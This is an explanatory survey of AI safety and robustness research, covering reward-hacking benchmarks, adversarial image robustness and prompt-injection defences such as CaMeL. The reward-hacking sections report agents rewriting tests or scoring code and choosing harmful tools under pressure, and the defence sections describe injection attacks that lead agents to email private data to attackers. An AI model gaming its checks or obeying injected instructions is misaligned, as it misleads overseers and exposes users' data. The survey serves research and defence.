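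A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flags 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The score also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks, since a shoe is much easier to spot than a rare skin disease. Ren and colleagues left this area out of their correlations because it had no well-established benchmarks. They note that researchers in the area commonly compare detectors on the same underlying model, so that a stronger model doesn't explain the better score.

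Safe exploration is about harm during learning. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to try a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, therefore records two totals, the reward for reaching goals and the cost of hitting things along the way. The usual aim is

maximise the expected reward, with the expected cost no greater than d

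where d is a limit the tester sets. Standard methods can often train an agent that roughly respects the limit at the end. They usually learn to do so by exceeding it many times first, which is harmless in a simulation but not in a factory. Engineers can do the dangerous part of the learning in a simulator, but the move to the real world is then another distribution shift.

A side effect is damage to something the task description left out. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, includes one where an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The agent's reward doesn't depend on the box, but a hidden score subtracts points for trapping it. Several methods do well on games like this by penalising changes that are hard to undo. But these methods don't determine which changes matter in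 an office or a large computer system, where almost everything an agent does changes something.

For current agents, developers look instead for actions that go beyond what the user authorised. In simulation, OpenAI ran two models on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming agent. GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI links the improvement to changes in training, including the choice of data and the way it grades answers. That is plausible, but Astra is also a newer model, and comparing two finished models can't show how much each change contributed.

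### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that new models were rewriting the tests or the scoring code in programming tasks, often successfully. This matters for all the measures above because a model that can tamper with its own test can get any score.

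Researchers must decide what counts as cheating before they can measure it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat by copying the expected answers into their programs or editing the file containing the tests. To detect cheating, the researchers ran tests the agents hadn't seen, used a language model as a judge, and checked whether the test files had been edited. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little.

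Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It averages the share of runs with cheating in each scenario. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the two highest rates in the table, which shows eight of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
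| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants the cheating rate to be very close to zero because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would more likely than not cheat at least once. The rate in a single scenario can also be much higher than the average.

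A general tendency to be safe doesn't fully explain these rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places for reward hacking, but two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resist prompt injection best. Attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against these two models, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

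Ability could still explain part of a low cheating rate, since a model that can easily do a task doesn't need to cheat on it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from information that happened to be available. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that current training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a stronger model would cheat less on any fixed set of tasks, even if it were just as likely to cheat when it couldn't find an honest solution.

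A tester can remove that advantage by making sure the honest approach never works. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, which gives an agent one safe tool that keeps failing and one harmful tool that works, while the pressure to finish increases. On average, the models chose the harmful tool 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%, slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen3 8B at 75.2%, so greater ability did not prevent harmful choices when the honest approach could not work.

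Some of the good behaviour also depended on the tool's name. OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool 2.2% of the time without pressure and 10.5% under the greatest pressure. When the tool had a harmless-sounding name, use under pressure rose to 40.3%, although the model still had a description of the damage the tool would do. Sehwag and Siegel conclude that many models avoid suspicious words instead of thinking through the consequences.

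Developers can also reduce cheating by closing loopholes in the environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut the cheating rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. This is real safety work, but it leaves the model unchanged, so the same model may cheat again in an environment that nobody has secured.

### Easy questions, every time

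Most of these benchmarks report an average, which can hide occasional failures on tasks that ought to be trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

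The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five could solve every group when allowed four tries. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average score fell to 85.8%, with individual scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that gets 97% of answers right, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to run a task thousands of times without checking the results. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

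Reliability on easy questions also seems to improve with ability. The gap between what a model could do at least once in four tries and what it did all four times ranged from 7.6 points for the steadiest of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the least steady. The group included small, fast models as well as the largest ones. So by the standard of Ren and colleagues, a better score on this exam would probably not be good evidence of separate safety work.

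Vision may improve more slowly. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a larger weakness with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

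## When is a problem called solved, partly solved or reframed?

Researchers use at least five criteria for deciding whether a robustness problem is solved, and a system can pass one and fail another. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained without any defence. It labelled 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. They also tested it with random noise of up to 0.03 of the brightness range, close to the usual attack limit of 8/255. The classifier correctly labelled 97.64% of the noisy copies of images it had originally labelled correctly.

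| Criterion | What it takes to pass | The ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Doing as well as a person on the same inputs | Fails, since people recognise most attacked images |
| Proof | A proof that covers every allowed change | Fails, since no proof can exist where an attack works |
| Adaptive attack | Experts who know the system try to break it and can't | Fails |
| Cost of a break | Attackers would spend more than they could gain | Depends on its use |
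| Residual risk | The remaining failures are rare enough to accept | Passes, if only random noise matters and 2% to 3% is acceptable |

The cost criterion is met when an attacker has no reason to try because the attack costs more than p × V, where p is the probability of success and V is what the attacker would gain. Attacking this network costs almost nothing, but if the network sorts somebody's holiday photographs, V is also about zero and nobody will attack it. The same network would fail the criterion if a bank used it to check identities.

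For small image changes, researchers largely agreed on the criterion beforehand, which makes this the best case to examine.

### How far scale can take image robustness

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem was still unsolved because researchers had used too little data and computing. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results:

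loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, though B and E also depend on the quality of the images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. Even with perfect synthetic images, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Matching human performance by scale alone is infeasible. By one study's estimate, it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That is roughly a billion times the computing used for the study's best model, which scored 73.71%.

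The formula predicted the losses for two sets of synthetic images left out of the fit, so it works well within the range tested. Extrapolating by a factor of a billion is much less reliable. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them. MeanSparse later added 1.57 points to the study's best model with very little extra computing, which the formula could not have predicted.

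Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already trained 320 networks to study the same question. The best accuracy at each level of computing roughly followed

accuracy = C × (computing)^0.01

where C is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the computing. This formula has no ceiling and would eventually pass 100%, so it can't confirm or refute a plateau at 90%.

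The slow growth may partly reflect a shortage of data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, while the 73.71% model used 300 million. They found that extra computing helped more when they included synthetic images. The two studies share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Their failed replication is at least as worrying as the formula. They followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58% but got 59.92%, even after repeatedly checking their code and settings. The 3.66-point gap is larger than any single improvement in the record since 2023.

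### When the label no longer fits

A plateau at 90% could mean that the method is limited or that some of the test images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three team members then labelled the unaltered versions.

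On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the plateau in the formula.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a reasonably clear picture of something else, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

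The study is small, and the labellers knew its purpose. The network had also misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some were hard to begin with. The 90.46% figure doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might fool them much more often.

Even so, the result shows that a perfect score at 8/255 is probably impossible, and to that extent the problem is badly posed. The result doesn't explain why networks do worse than people.

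| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

Removing the bad images raises both scores but barely changes the gap between them. Small-change robustness therefore counts as partly solved under the human criterion, and most of the remaining failures are on images that people can still read.

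### Attackers who don't need small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to how the problem was framed. Many papers on defences presented small image changes as a security threat, so the team looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. They sorted attackers by the inputs each could submit.

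| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks innocent | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

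Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, because the viewers don't mind. The favourite example in the defence papers was a stop sign with subtle changes that fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

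Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers clean accuracy. The record CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one unaltered image in 16.

One experiment used the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken at its stated budget of 0.3. When any change to the background was allowed as long as the digit stayed intact, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across the image also caused a misclassification, typically within six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

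Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, recorded his disagreement with part of it in the text. His coauthors held that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that vulnerability depends on how easily an attacker can find a mistake and repeat it. An attack that takes one step along the gradient reaches a single predictable point, a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, but it fools most undefended networks.

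Goodfellow advises choosing a model by how often attackers are likely to appear. Operators of spam filters can do this because they know roughly what share of their mail is hostile, but designers of new systems usually don't have that information.

The reframing broadens the problem. An attacker who can change an image in any way that preserves its content can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails on small changes also fails the broader test.

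### From the worst case to most cases

Other researchers have made the question easier. Probabilistic robustness replaces "does any allowed change fool the network?" with "how often does a random change fool it?" For an image x with correct label y, it is

the probability that f(x + δ) = y

where δ is random noise within the budget. Testers can estimate this by sampling. Zhang and colleagues argue that it suits many applications better, because users often need failures to be rare and can accept that some exist. Their benchmark covers 229 models, including these three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design:

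| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Images with random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Attacked images | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

They conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But the two noise columns count only images that the network got right without noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all images. By this estimate, adversarial training protects well against heavy noise but does worse than training on noise when the noise is mild. With noise up to 0.03, the adversarially trained network gets about 84% of images right, compared with 93% for the network trained on noise. With noise up to 0.12, it gets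 about 80% right, compared with 66%.

The easier question leaves out the attacker, who doesn't choose changes at random. Two of these networks therefore do very well under mild noise but have no resistance to AutoAttack. The answer also depends on the kind of noise the tester picks, and independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of fog or a scratched lens. An acceptable failure rate may be enough when the concern is a faulty sensor, but the original problem remains when the concern is security.

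### Limiting what a prompt injection can do

Training a model to ignore hidden instructions has not worked reliably. Some researchers now assume the model will sometimes be fooled, and design the surrounding system to limit the harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of using two language models with different powers.

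Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes, and an attacker has hidden in the notes an instruction to email them to a stranger.

1. The first model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, have them summarised, send the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. The second model reads the notes and summarises them. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
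4. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie.

The hidden instruction never reaches the model that decides what to do. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can only change the value of a variable, which here is the text of the summary. An attacker can still do harm by planting a different address in the notes if the program takes Julie's address from them. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its origin, and a security policy can forbid sending private data to an address from an untrusted source.

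Agents complete fewer tasks under this protection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that an undefended agent completed 86.5% of its tasks and that 49.1% of attacks on it succeeded. With a strict version of CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks. With Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, the agent completed 81.4% of its tasks and 22.2% of attacks succeeded. A defence's success also depends heavily on the kind of attack. In *AutoDojo*, Progent was the only one of five defences that still worked on a GPT-4o-mini agent once the attacks adapted.

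CaMeL may reduce task success less as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 industrial tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which were presumably better at writing a complete program in advance.

They also found a gap in the guarantee. In one test, a database agent, a coordinating agent and a messaging agent each ran CaMeL, and the database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but put a summary of them into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents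 through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

The reason for the 0.0% score matters more than the score itself. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.0% without any defence, and the researchers warn that this doesn't make it immune to stronger attacks. Separate channels keep untrusted text out of the instructions by design, provided that the interpreter works correctly.

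Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out beforehand what to do in all the likely situations, such as when a cookie notice appears. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

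An attacker can still choose which branch of its plan the agent follows. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it as planned. In another, Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the model reading the screen reported the wrong place to click. This is closer to a real use for pixel attacks than anything Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018, although an attacker who owns the advertisement doesn't have to keep the changes small.

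Some tasks can't be planned in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a user who asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, and without security policies the attack succeeded. Several other designs fail on the same kind of case, which the paper calls the "semantic limit" of this approach. No design can separate what the user wants from what the file says when the user wants the agent to obey the file. *AutoDojo* finds that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets the content determine the action, and people often delegate work in this way. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

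Newer designs are meant to preserve more of the agent's useful work. *APPA* (2026) gives the agent a safe way to continue where older systems would stop, and reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64.2% to 91% of the useful work done. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate of those attacks below about 0.2%. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful fixed attacks when the agent has an ideal policy for each task. When a language model chose the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios. As with verified software, somebody still has to write down what the agent may do.

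Of these reframings, only this one has produced a guarantee, which is that an injection can't add actions to the plan. The original question of whether a model can reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's is still open.

### Is research on language models making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their six cases include jailbreaks and unlearning. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of a single training example. For a small classifier, researchers could define success exactly, as a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen the example. Now developers want a model to forget everything about biological weapons but keep its knowledge of biology, and nobody can say exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

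A third case is the attempt to build models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. This attacker may change the model as well as its input, whereas an attacker on an image classifier may change only the image. Testers therefore have far more possible attacks to search and many more settings to get wrong.

They discuss four opposing views.

One view is that researchers are finally working on the real problem, that small image changes were always a simplification, and that the new problems look harder because they are the ones that matter. Rando and colleagues accept that showing an attack on a real product is useful even when "harm" has no exact definition. But for scientific understanding, they want narrower problems with clear rules, and they suggest that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving the broader ones.

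Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must answer "cat" for some pictures and not others. One counterargument is that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes even an absolute ban hard to define and test.

Layers of protection such as filters and monitoring do protect users and may be enough, but a complicated and secret system is hard for outsiders to test. Keeping researchers away from systems has led to serious breaches in the past.

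Newer models are probably harder to attack on average. But most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack, and the worst case seems to have barely improved.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, an independent group, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), reached a similar diagnosis about testing. They trace how small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges add noise at each stage, sometimes so much that nobody can compare two defences fairly. They are more hopeful about the remedy and propose guidelines for reducing the noise. They also give practical reasons for the present limits.

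The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* allows for progress on average, despite its title. Much of the remaining dispute is about what should count as progress. The UK AI Security Institute's team has broken every system it tested, which supports the pessimists if a system must survive every expert attack. But the work needed to break a system rose from minutes to hours, which is progress if the criterion includes the attacker's effort.

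The work on prompt injection supports the position paper's advice more than its pessimism. Researchers have made measurable progress on the narrow, clearly defined problem of preventing an injection from adding actions to the plan. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the position paper, also worked on the computer-use version of CaMeL.

### The criteria applied

| | Small image changes | Network verification | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
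|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Not met: 75% against about 90% | No useful comparison | No agreed comparison | No agreed comparison |
| Proof | Met for about a third of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, on networks trained for it | Met for small networks and narrow properties | Not met for any full chat model | Met for the agent's plan in CaMeL-style designs, but not for the data it handles |
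| Adaptive attack | Adversarial training has held up, on at most 75% of images | Not met: planted flaws have misled leading verifiers | Not met: experts still get through | Some system designs hold up; many other defences fail |
| Cost of a break | Low with standard software | Not measured | From about $58 to over $14,200 by random search, depending on the model | Seldom measured |
| Residual risk | Acceptable for some uses with random noise, not with attackers | Unknown rate of false proofs | No agreed limit | Depends on what the agent is allowed to do |
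| Status | Partly solved, and badly posed for about 7% of images | Partly solved | Unsolved, though breaking the best models takes more work | Reframed, and partly solved for tasks that a model can plan in advance |
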